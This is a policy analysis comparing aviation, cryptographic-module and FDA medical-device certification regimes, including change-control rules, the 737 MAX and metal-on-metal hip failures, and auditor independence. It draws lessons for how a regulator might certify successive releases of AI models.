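The FDA may further reduce its reviews of some AI devices. In December 2025, it asked for comments on exempting several types of radiology software from 510(k) clearance (FDA, 2025), and in September 2026 it published another notice on the subject. Exempt devices have no public clearance summary.

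A product's intended use also determines whether the FDA regulates it at all. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law excludes software for hospital administration and general wellness, among other purposes. The FDA does not review general-purpose chatbots either, although many people ask them for medical advice. In 2024, Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added personalised wellness recommendations written by generative AI and said it did not need to submit them to the FDA, according to MedTech Dive.

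### Large language models and specific uses

Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised a device built on a large language model. In June 2026, UpDoc announced that its app was the first cleared medical software to use such models with patients, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. But a health department spokesperson later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised no device with generative AI, and Mesko also counted none.

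The app's design probably explains the contradiction. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, a language model talks to the patient while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose. The FDA's decision summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but not a language model. It lists only two differences from the predicate: the supported insulins and a plan for future changes. The FDA seems to have judged UpDoc as a dose calculator, so the clearance is not good evidence that the agency knows how to evaluate a language model's medical advice.

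The case also shows a weakness of the public list. The FDA wants to mark devices that use language models, and its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* encourages companies to disclose this in their public summaries. If a company leaves it out, readers cannot learn it from the summary.

The company Aidoc uses one large model, called CARE, to detect many conditions on scans, but the FDA clears it for particular findings. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* (2026) reports that a clearance in January covered 11 new uses, which Aidoc combined with three cleared earlier. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* records that in February the FDA cleared another product for a collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, a large aortic aneurysm, and shoulder fractures or dislocations. These clearances do not allow Aidoc to market the model for any other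 condition.

Several products that openly use generative AI are at an earlier stage. The FDA has given some of them, including a patient-facing app from RecovryAI, a "breakthrough" designation, which gives the company more contact with reviewers but does not authorise the product. A pilot programme called TEMPO exempts participants from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, MedTech Dive reports.

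In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not set policy. Device software has traditionally been evaluated through extensive tests across a representative sample of inputs and outputs. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA's warning that generative AI's range of inputs and outputs may be too large for this to be practical. One alternative is to assess the software's competence with benchmarks, much as doctors are assessed through examinations and supervision. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

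The paper also suggests that when devices are built on another company's model, the model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about it. Reviewers would consult the file when a device maker applied. Drug makers' suppliers already use such files to protect their recipes. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). A hospital could not look up the file or treat its existence as FDA approval of the model.

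## Keeping a certificate true when the product changes

Certifiers approve a particular version of a product, but makers keep changing it. If every change needed a full review, makers would have a reason to leave known faults unfixed, but with no reviews the certificate would eventually describe a version that is no longer sold. The FAA, NIST and the FDA all try to review only the changes that matter, but they differ on which changes those are.

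### Minor changes, major changes and new aircraft

The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* classifies a change to an aircraft as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise. For a minor change, the company can use an FAA-accepted approval method and send in the data afterwards. For a major change, it must give the FAA the data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, and sign a statement of compliance.

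Some changes are too big for an amendment. Under eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a company must apply for a new certificate if a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA needs a substantially complete investigation.

Manufacturers have good reason to stay below that limit, because an amended design may not have to meet all the latest rules. The FAA restricted this advantage in 2000, explaining in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* that manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes. A later notice of the same title adds that the small changes had added up to significant differences from the original product.

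The resulting "changed product rule", section 21.101, requires the change and the areas it affects to meet the regulations in force when the company applies for the change, with three main exceptions. The company may use older versions if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, for areas that the change does not affect, or where complying with the newer version would be impractical or would add little to safety. Parts of the 737 MAX could therefore rely on a certificate from the 1960s.

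The FAA considers a change together with all earlier relevant changes when deciding whether it is significant. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. An AI certifier could adopt the test about assumptions almost word for word. If testers had assumed that a model could not use the internet, giving it a web browser would be a significant change, even if it took little code.

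### The security patch that ends a validation

A FIPS 140 validation covers an exact version of a module, so even a fix can leave the module unvalidated. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated in August 2026) confirms that a patched module is not validated, while the original version keeps its validation. An agency may therefore have to choose between a validated module with a known vulnerability and a safer one without a certificate.

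NIST strongly recommends installing the patch but leaves the decision to each agency, because the programme has neither the information nor the authority to make it. NIST also urges vendors to have a laboratory test the patched version quickly and submit it through a faster procedure.

That procedure is one of twelve types of submission in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025, since archived). The table shows six common cases. Regression tests repeat earlier tests to check that a change has not broken anything.

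| What the vendor changed | Testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details | None | Same certificate and end date |
| Code that does not affect security | The laboratory confirms this and tests the requirements involved | Same certificate and end date |
| The systems on which the module runs | Algorithm tests on the new systems and all regression tests | Same certificate and end date |
| Code with a published vulnerability | The requirements involved and some regression tests | Same certificate and end date, but the old version normally comes off |
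| Less than 30% of the security features | The requirements involved and all regression tests, under current guidance | New certificate, normally for five years |
| More than 30% | Full validation | New certificate, normally for five years |

The laboratory calculates the percentage separately for several categories, including algorithms, security services and self-tests, and no category may exceed 30%. If a module has ten security services and the vendor changes two, the figure for services is 20%. The method is easy to check but crude, because a harmless change to a service counts as much as a disastrous one.

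A vendor could change a quarter of its module, get a new certificate, and then change another quarter. After a few rounds, little of the original might remain. The product would still have been tested, because each round includes the full regression tests and must meet the current guidance.

The procedure for vulnerabilities is faster partly because the vendor does not have to meet most guidance issued since the original validation. In return, the vendor may not add unrelated changes. Once the repaired version is validated, the old one normally counts as revoked, so an agency that has not yet installed the patch has an unvalidated module. AI developers could get a similar fast route for urgent repairs to safeguards, provided they did not use it to add new features.

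### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The maker of a 510(k) device needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, such as a new material or energy source, or for a major change in intended use. The rule for PMA devices is stricter because any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplement to the approval unless an exception applies. Companies record smaller changes in their own files and, for PMA devices, include them in periodic reports to the FDA.

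These rules discourage companies from improving AI software, which they could otherwise retrain whenever they had new data. In December 2022 Congress therefore authorized predetermined change control plans. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the company can then make any change that follows the plan without another submission. A plan can also cover changes that the software makes to itself.

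One example is Fibresolve, a program that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 along with a plan for changing it. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the program uses version 1.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. The plan, set in advance, required the company to show that version 2 was less than ten percentage points worse than version 1. Version 1 detected 34 of the 83 cases and version 2 detected 37, a gain of 3.6 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of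 9.1, so version 2 passed easily. It also passed on specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the program correctly classifies as negative.

The result does not show that version 2 is better, since the gain could be due to chance. The margin was also wide for a program that had detected only 41% of cases. Using the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but a company that reuses them repeatedly could gradually fit its software to the test.

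Comparing each new version with the originally authorised one is a useful safeguard against accumulated losses. If each version only had to be less than ten points worse than the one before, four updates could each lose nine points, for a total of 36. Comparison with the original keeps the total loss below ten. Similarly, the law says that a competitor using such a device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

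*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* points out that plans cover only changes a company can anticipate when it applies, and that anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative AI. The EU's AI Act also exempts changes defined in advance from a new assessment, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, it does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

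Readers of public records may also miss the changes. Fibresolve 2 needed no new submission, so it shares an authorisation number with version 1. A register of AI models should list every version in use, including those that needed no new review.

### Products built on certified products

Companies other than the manufacturer often modify aircraft, for example to install satellite antennas or turn airliners into freighters. For a major change, they need a supplemental type certificate, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) covers in a separate subpart. The supplement approves the change and relies on the original certificate for the rest of the aircraft. A holder who lets someone else use the supplement to alter an aircraft must give that person written permission. A company that fine-tunes another developer's AI model could apply for a similar supplement and take responsibility for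 the part it changed.

In cryptography, a vendor can sell another company's validated module under its own name. A laboratory must confirm that the two are identical, and the original maker must agree in writing. The new certificate has its own number but keeps the original end date. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024), if a module contains another validated module that moves to the historical list, the outer module can move there too.

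A 510(k) clearance carries much less evidence from one device to the next. Suppose the FDA clears device B because it resembles device A, then clears device C because it resembles B. C may differ considerably from A, and A may never have been tested in a trial. Clearances don't expire, and C can stay on the market after A's maker has withdrawn A.

### How small steps led to an untested hip

In the early 2000s, surgeons began to use more artificial hips with a metal ball in a metal socket, hoping they would last longer in young, active patients than the usual metal-and-plastic ones. The FDA classified such hips as high-risk, but it cleared one of them, DePuy's ASR XL, through 510(k) without a clinical trial.

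DePuy had cited different predicates for different parts, including the cup, the ball and the stem. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the implant's chain of predicates through 95 devices, going back about 50 years to three metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed or caused reactions to the metal.

DePuy also wanted to sell a version that covered the head of the thigh bone instead of replacing it. Its bearing had the same design as the ASR XL's, but the FDA found no suitable predicate and required a PMA. In August 2009, when American surgeons were already implanting the ASR XL, the agency told DePuy that its evidence of the new version's safety and effectiveness was inadequate.

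That year, Australia's joint registry reported that 9.3% of patients with an ASR XL had needed another operation within five years, compared with 3.4% of those with metal-on-plastic hips. British data later showed a rate of 13% for the ASR XL. DePuy recalled the implant in August 2010. In 2016 the FDA began to require a PMA for metal-on-metal total hip replacements.

Each comparison in the chain may have looked reasonable, but small changes to an artificial joint can greatly alter how it wears. The FDA compared each device only with its predicates, not with a fixed standard. The FAA would have considered the accumulated changes, and a FIPS 140 laboratory would have repeated its tests.

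A company can still use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA ordered its removal or a court found that the maker had misrepresented it, according to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013). *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices have a recalled predicate. Research summarised in *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* found that these devices are also more likely to be recalled themselves. That does not prove that they inherited the fault, since some kinds of device are riskier than others.

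### Monitoring and withdrawal

Aircraft manufacturers must report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours of identifying them. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to operators. A directive can require an inspection, a repair or an immediate halt to flying. If the design has to change, the manufacturer must submit a correction at the FAA's request and, once the FAA approves it, make the details available to all operators.

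The FAA can stop flights without cancelling an aircraft's type certificate. In January 2013, after batteries failed on two Boeing 787s, it ordered US operators to ground their 787s, and in April it approved a new battery design. The type certificate remained in force throughout. The FAA did suspend the DC-10's certificate in June 1979, after a crash in Chicago killed 273 people, and restored it five weeks later.

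When somebody reports a flaw in a validated cryptographic module, NIST, its Canadian partner and the laboratory investigate. The two governments can then revoke the validation, add a warning to the module's public entry or do nothing. False information in an application is also grounds for revocation. A vendor that reports its own problem and proposes a date for fixing it has a better chance of keeping its module on the active list in the meantime. An AI certifier would need a similar incentive, since developers will often be the first to learn that a safeguard has failed.

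The FDA depends more on companies. Most device recalls are voluntary, although the agency can order one if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. It must normally offer a company a hearing, which can take years, before withdrawing a drug's approval against its wishes. For example, the FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births, on condition that a further trial confirm the benefit. In 2019, the trial found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020 and did so in April 2023.

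An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer at once. If people have downloaded the model, neither the developer nor a certifier can recall the copies.

### When an approved algorithm weakens

A certificate can also become misleading when nobody has touched the product. Several findings in late 2026 raised this possibility for cryptography.

RSA, a common encryption method, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. In September an Anthropic researcher used the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that this was the second record in 16 days, but that ordinary computers still could not factor the 2,048-bit numbers used in practice.

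On 30 November Anthropic published a paper on theoretical attacks against post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The paper left RSA intact, according to *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Ferreira, 2026). *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai said it would not threaten today's encryption.

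The NSA advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, and leading technology companies issued a joint warning. NIST (2026) issued its own statement on 3 December. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the NSA's advice and the joint warning to unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic, and adds that, as far as is publicly known, nobody has "cracked" encryption. Buyers therefore have to judge how urgent the move is without seeing the findings behind the NSA's advice.

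NIST normally announces well in advance that an algorithm will lose its approval. Vendors that submit a corrected module before the deadline can stay on the active list during the review. NIST does not promise this if the programme considers the security problem unacceptable, so it can still act quickly.

If a widely used algorithm were suddenly broken, the FIPS 140 validation program would still have two bad choices: keep certificates active for modules that no longer protected data, or move much of the list to historical status at once. Few replacements would be ready, because few validated modules support post-quantum algorithms. Historical status would at least warn agencies that kept using the old modules.

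An AI model's test results can become outdated in the same way, even if the developer changes nothing. Somebody may discover a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, or a method that gets much better results from it. An AI certifier would therefore need the power to reopen a certificate because of new knowledge as well as changes to the product.

### Sorting changes to an AI model

Under the rules, different changes to an AI model need different levels of review. In the table, a minor change needs no new decision from the certifier, a major change needs the certifier's approval, and a new product needs a full review. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and fine-tuning is additional training that adjusts them. A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Tools are programs the model can operate, such as a web browser.

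| Change | FAA logic | FIPS 140 logic | FDA device logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights from a new training run | New product | New product | New product |
| Fine-tuning | Major | Major, or a new product above the 30% limit | Major, unless an approved plan covers it |
| System prompt | Minor if safety-related behaviour stays the same, otherwise major | Outside the certificate if the boundary leaves it out; otherwise minor or major | Minor, unless it could significantly affect safety or changes the intended use |
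| New tools | Major, and significant if testers assumed the model did not have them | Major, as a new operating environment | Major, especially if they allow a new use |
| Different safeguards | Major | Major, with a faster route for repairs | Major, unless an approved plan covers it |
| More computation for each answer | Major, like an increase in engine thrust | No change if the code and settings stay the same | Major if it could significantly affect safety |

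The regimes differ most in how they treat computation. Many AI models do better on hard tasks when the developer lets them run for longer, even though their weights stay the same. A certifier that checked only for changes to the code would miss this improvement. The data sheet for the 737-100 limits take-off thrust to five minutes, and an AI certificate could similarly state how much computation the testers allowed for each task.

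The size of a change to a model is a poor guide to its effect. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and leave most of its other behaviour intact, so a 30% limit on altered weights would be easy to calculate but nearly useless. The FAA and FDA consider the effect of a change instead, but nobody can reliably predict that effect for a large neural network without testing the changed model.

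An AI certifier could avoid much of this argument by requiring a fixed set of automated regression tests after every change to the weights, prompt, tools or safeguards, and using the results to decide whether the change was minor. Repeating automated tests on a model costs far less than repeating flight tests.

### One developer's releases and three review times

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026. By 1 December, 145 days later, it had followed this with at least two more models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The average gap was therefore no more than:

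145 ÷ 2 = 72.5 days

Dividing a review time by 72.5 gives the number of newer models OpenAI would release during the review at this pace. If OpenAI submitted every model, the result would also be the average number of its models under review at any time.

| Review | Days | Newer models by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) for the UpDoc diabetes app | 85 | 1.2 |
| PMA, according to the FDA's goal | 180 | 2.5 |
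| FIPS 140, an Intel network module | At least 341 | 4.7 |
| FIPS 140, an Amazon security module | At least 377 | 5.2 |
| Type certificate amendment for the 737-8 | About 1,870 | 26 |

The periods are not strictly comparable, because the figure for the 737-8 includes much of the aircraft's development, while the FDA's goal excludes time spent waiting for the company. Even the shortest review would have ended after the next model came out.

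Most of the FIPS 140 time was spent in a queue. The Intel module waited 250 days for its review to begin, and the remaining steps took 91 days, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the module. The Amazon module waited 329 days, and the remaining steps took 48, according to its *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. By 30 November 2026, most waits were much shorter. Of the 13 modules waiting for review on NIST's list, nine had been there for 33 days or less, although four from SK hynix had been there since 2025. With enough reviewers, a certifier could therefore finish this kind of review in roughly the time between two OpenAI model releases.

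Reviewing each model before release need not permanently slow the pace of releases. Executive Order 14409 limits early access to 30 days. If each review took that long, every model would come out up to 30 days later, but the gap between models could stay the same. A late certificate would also have some value, because a hospital may keep using an older version long after a newer one comes out.

A change control plan could make many of the smaller reviews unnecessary. It might cover updates to the system prompt, stronger safeguards and limited fine-tuning. After each change, the developer would repeat the agreed tests, compare the results with those of the originally certified version, and enter the new version in a public register.

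If the plan had excluded large gains in cyber capability, it would not have covered the step from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra, because the UK institute's cyber-range tests showed such a gain. GPT-6 Astra would then have needed a full review, which is the right outcome.

The step to GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to classify. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run on the range, so their success rates can't show whether the newer one is more capable. The plan would need harder tests, or another measure such as the cost of each successful attack, before it could allow the new model.

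Suppose that OpenAI had made ten changes in those 145 days: eight small updates and the two new models. Without a plan, a cautious certifier might have reviewed all ten. A plan could have allowed it to review only the two models, or only GPT-6 Astra if better tests had shown little further change. This would have avoided most of the reviews but would not have made the review of GPT-6 Astra any faster.

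## Keeping testers and certifiers independent

Testers who repeat a model's tests after each update must be willing to report bad results, and certifiers must be willing to act on them. Either can lose that willingness if the applicant pays the tester, the certifier depends on the applicant's knowledge or fees, staff move between the applicant and the certifier, or political superiors direct the certifier.

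### When the applicant pays the tester

A vendor chooses and pays the laboratory that tests its cryptographic module, so a strict laboratory risks losing business to a lenient one. The safeguards are accreditation and official review of every report. According to early NIST figures, the laboratories found security flaws in about half of the first 164 modules they tested. This suggests that they were not simply passing every module they were paid to test, although the figures can't show how many flaws they missed.

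Drug trials have a similar problem. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that industry-funded studies of drugs and devices were about 27% more likely than others to report favourable results on effectiveness.

The best evidence on hired auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new auditing system.

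| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | The factory paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a fixed fee |
| Checks on the auditor | Few | An independent team repeated a random sample of the measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant. The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

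Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones. However, the experiment made all the changes in the table at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Random assignment without repeat measurements might have achieved much less.

### AI companies and their evaluators

Under the September accord, each AI company is to hire its own auditor, which resembles Gujarat's usual system. Anthropic already has such an arrangement. In September it named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty's staff work inside Anthropic. Anthropic pays Faculty and has said that this is not how evaluation should work, according to a headline linked in Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

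An evaluator also needs permission to publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single customer.

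Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, it keeps the right to review and approve reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

METR (2026) had worked under tighter terms that June. In a note at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text, so readers know about the restriction but not whether it changed anything.

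Even an unpaid tester may depend on the developer for access, and so have a reason to stay on good terms with it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports in September that neither company would let the UK's AI Security Institute test its new models, though the institute had tested two new OpenAI models by December.

The Gujarat results suggest a better arrangement. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the certifier could assign an accredited auditor to each model and repeat a random sample of the tests. The developer would have to keep the tested version available for the repeat tests. Developers would reasonably object to an auditor that also works for a rival, so the certifier would need to let them challenge an assignment for a stated reason, but should not let them choose the replacement.

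### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Certifiers also depend on applicants for knowledge. Boeing's engineers knew the 737 MAX far better than the FAA did, and the FAA relied on the company to do much of the certification work and to report anything unusual.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some steep manoeuvres, this made the controls feel lighter than the rules allow, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS originally worked only at high speed, needed signals from two kinds of sensor, and could tilt the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds. It could now tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, repeatedly, based on one sensor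 that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight control software, in normal flight as a "major" failure because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The FAA's single-failure rule covers catastrophic failures but not major ones, so the rating allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor.

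The FAA initially delegated 28 of the Boeing 737 MAX 8's 87 certification plans to Boeing's own authorised unit. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department inspector general's *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (2020). The delegated work included the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

Important information did not reach the officials who needed it:

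- Boeing did not submit certification documents that explained the more powerful version of MCAS. Some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training did not.
- Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed while its training specialists still believed that the software worked only in rare, high-speed conditions.
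- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA.

Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the software. It had promised customers that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training for the MAX, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did.

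On 29 October 2018, false readings from one sensor led MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX repeatedly until the plane crashed. The FAA reminded pilots how to regain control but let the fleet keep flying. In a risk analysis, the FAA estimated that the design, if not corrected, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other regulators had acted. The two crashes killed 346 people, as ch-aviation recounts.

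### The official findings

The FAA invited NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to join it in reviewing the 737 MAX's certification. Their *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019) found that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete function. Information about it was spread across documents and went to separate groups of officials, who could not see its full effect. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 staff, while Boeing's authorised unit had about 1,500 members.

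The House transportation committee's majority staff report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed both Boeing's faulty assumptions and concealment and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding unit members said they had felt undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted to the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, in 2022.

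A special committee that advised the Transportation Department in 2020, however, considered the delegation system sound. It recommended improvements but doubted that treating the MAX as an entirely new design would have made it safer. The FAA maintains that it has never let companies certify themselves and points out that Congress repeatedly told it to delegate more.

Both defences are partly valid. The FAA could not have designed or even fully analysed the MAX with its own staff, and some of its employees did know about the change to MCAS. The certification failed largely because nobody was required to bring that knowledge together and reconsider the safety rating, and more FAA staff would have helped only if they had known what to ask.

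### The reform act and Boeing's powers in 2026

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. In addition to the duty to disclose safety-critical information, the act made several changes to delegation:

- The FAA must approve each person who joins a company's authorised unit, and gives unit members an adviser at the agency whom they can contact directly.
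- It may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the underlying assumptions, including assumptions about how pilots will react.
- Company managers who put improper pressure on unit members face civil penalties.
- The FAA may not reward its own staff for meeting a manufacturer's schedule.

The act had some effect on the 737-7, which was approved in August 2026. The FAA kept more of the certification work for itself and required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts to satisfy the act and accident investigators' recommendations. Boeing's internal culture changed more slowly. An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to give managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against members, but retaliation could still occur.

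The FAA also took back Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, first for the 737 MAX in 2019 and then, because of production faults, for the 787 in 2022. Boeing kept its broader authorisation, which the FAA renewed for three years from June 2025.

From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) found that production quality was comparable whichever of them issued the certificate, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all new aircraft of both models. It argues that its inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they can find problems sooner.

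An accident in January 2024 supports that argument. A panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The FAA itself had issued the aircraft's airworthiness certificate a few months earlier, but an independent inspector at the end of the production line could not see that bolts were missing behind a finished cabin wall.

The alternating weeks were a simple way to test a delegated certifier, and an AI programme could use the same method. But the comparison covered only production, so it can't show whether Boeing would now tell the FAA about a flaw in a new design.

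### Fees and deadlines at the FDA

Companies have paid fees to the FDA for drug reviews since 1992. Fees make up just over half of the agency's fiscal year 2026 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). The share is much higher for human drugs.

| Programme | Budget, 2026 | From fees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drugs | $2,498 million | $1,813 million | 73% |
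| Medical devices | $914 million | $459 million | 50% |
| Human foods | $1,185 million | $13 million | 1% |
| Whole agency | $7,069 million | $3,641 million | 52% |

In 2021 the share for human drugs was 65%.

An applicant pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its product, so the agency doesn't earn more by approving it. The law also requires fees to supplement congressional funding, not replace it. However, Congress must renew the main fee programmes every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with industry before each renewal. According to the National Law Review, the four main programmes for human drugs and medical devices expire by the end of the 2027 fiscal year, so industry again has a chance to influence how the FDA works.

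Companies mainly wanted faster decisions in return for the fees. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The deadlines may also have made reviewers less careful.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, looked at when the FDA had approved new drugs and what happened to the drugs afterwards. Once deadlines existed, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. The researchers then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

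| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of withdrawal were five and a half times as high. The intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn, so the true effect could be small or very large.

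FDA staff replied in the same journal that the researchers had misclassified some drugs, and that the staff's own analysis found no significant effect. Carpenter's group corrected its data but stood by its conclusion. Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review. Reviewers would then tend to decide on them just before the deadline, and the drugs would also tend to cause more trouble later, even if nobody had rushed.

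Later work has supported the association but not settled its cause. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Downing et al., 2017) examined 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had later safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of the others. The study used a broader measure of safety problems than the earlier one, including FDA safety announcements.

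For an AI certifier, the lesson is more about deadlines than money. A fixed limit, such as the 30 days in Executive Order 14409, protects developers from indefinite delay, but a certifier that runs out of time should be able to record that its review is incomplete. If it can only approve or object, it will be tempted to approve models it hasn't finished testing.

### Staff who change sides

An official who hopes to work for an applicant may go easy on it, even if no one tells or pays them to. A former FAA employee who certified or inspected a company's work may not represent that company before the agency for two years after leaving. In 2020, Congress extended this rule, which already covered flight inspectors, to staff who certify designs. The rule does not stop a former official from joining the company and advising colleagues privately.

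Moves from regulator to industry are common. *Future jobs of US Food and Drug Administration's haematology-oncology medical reviewers* (Bien and Prasad, 2016) traced 26 reviewers of cancer drugs who had left the FDA. Fifteen later worked for or advised drug companies. The study did not examine whether their decisions had favoured those companies. There is better evidence of favouritism at the US patent office, where *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

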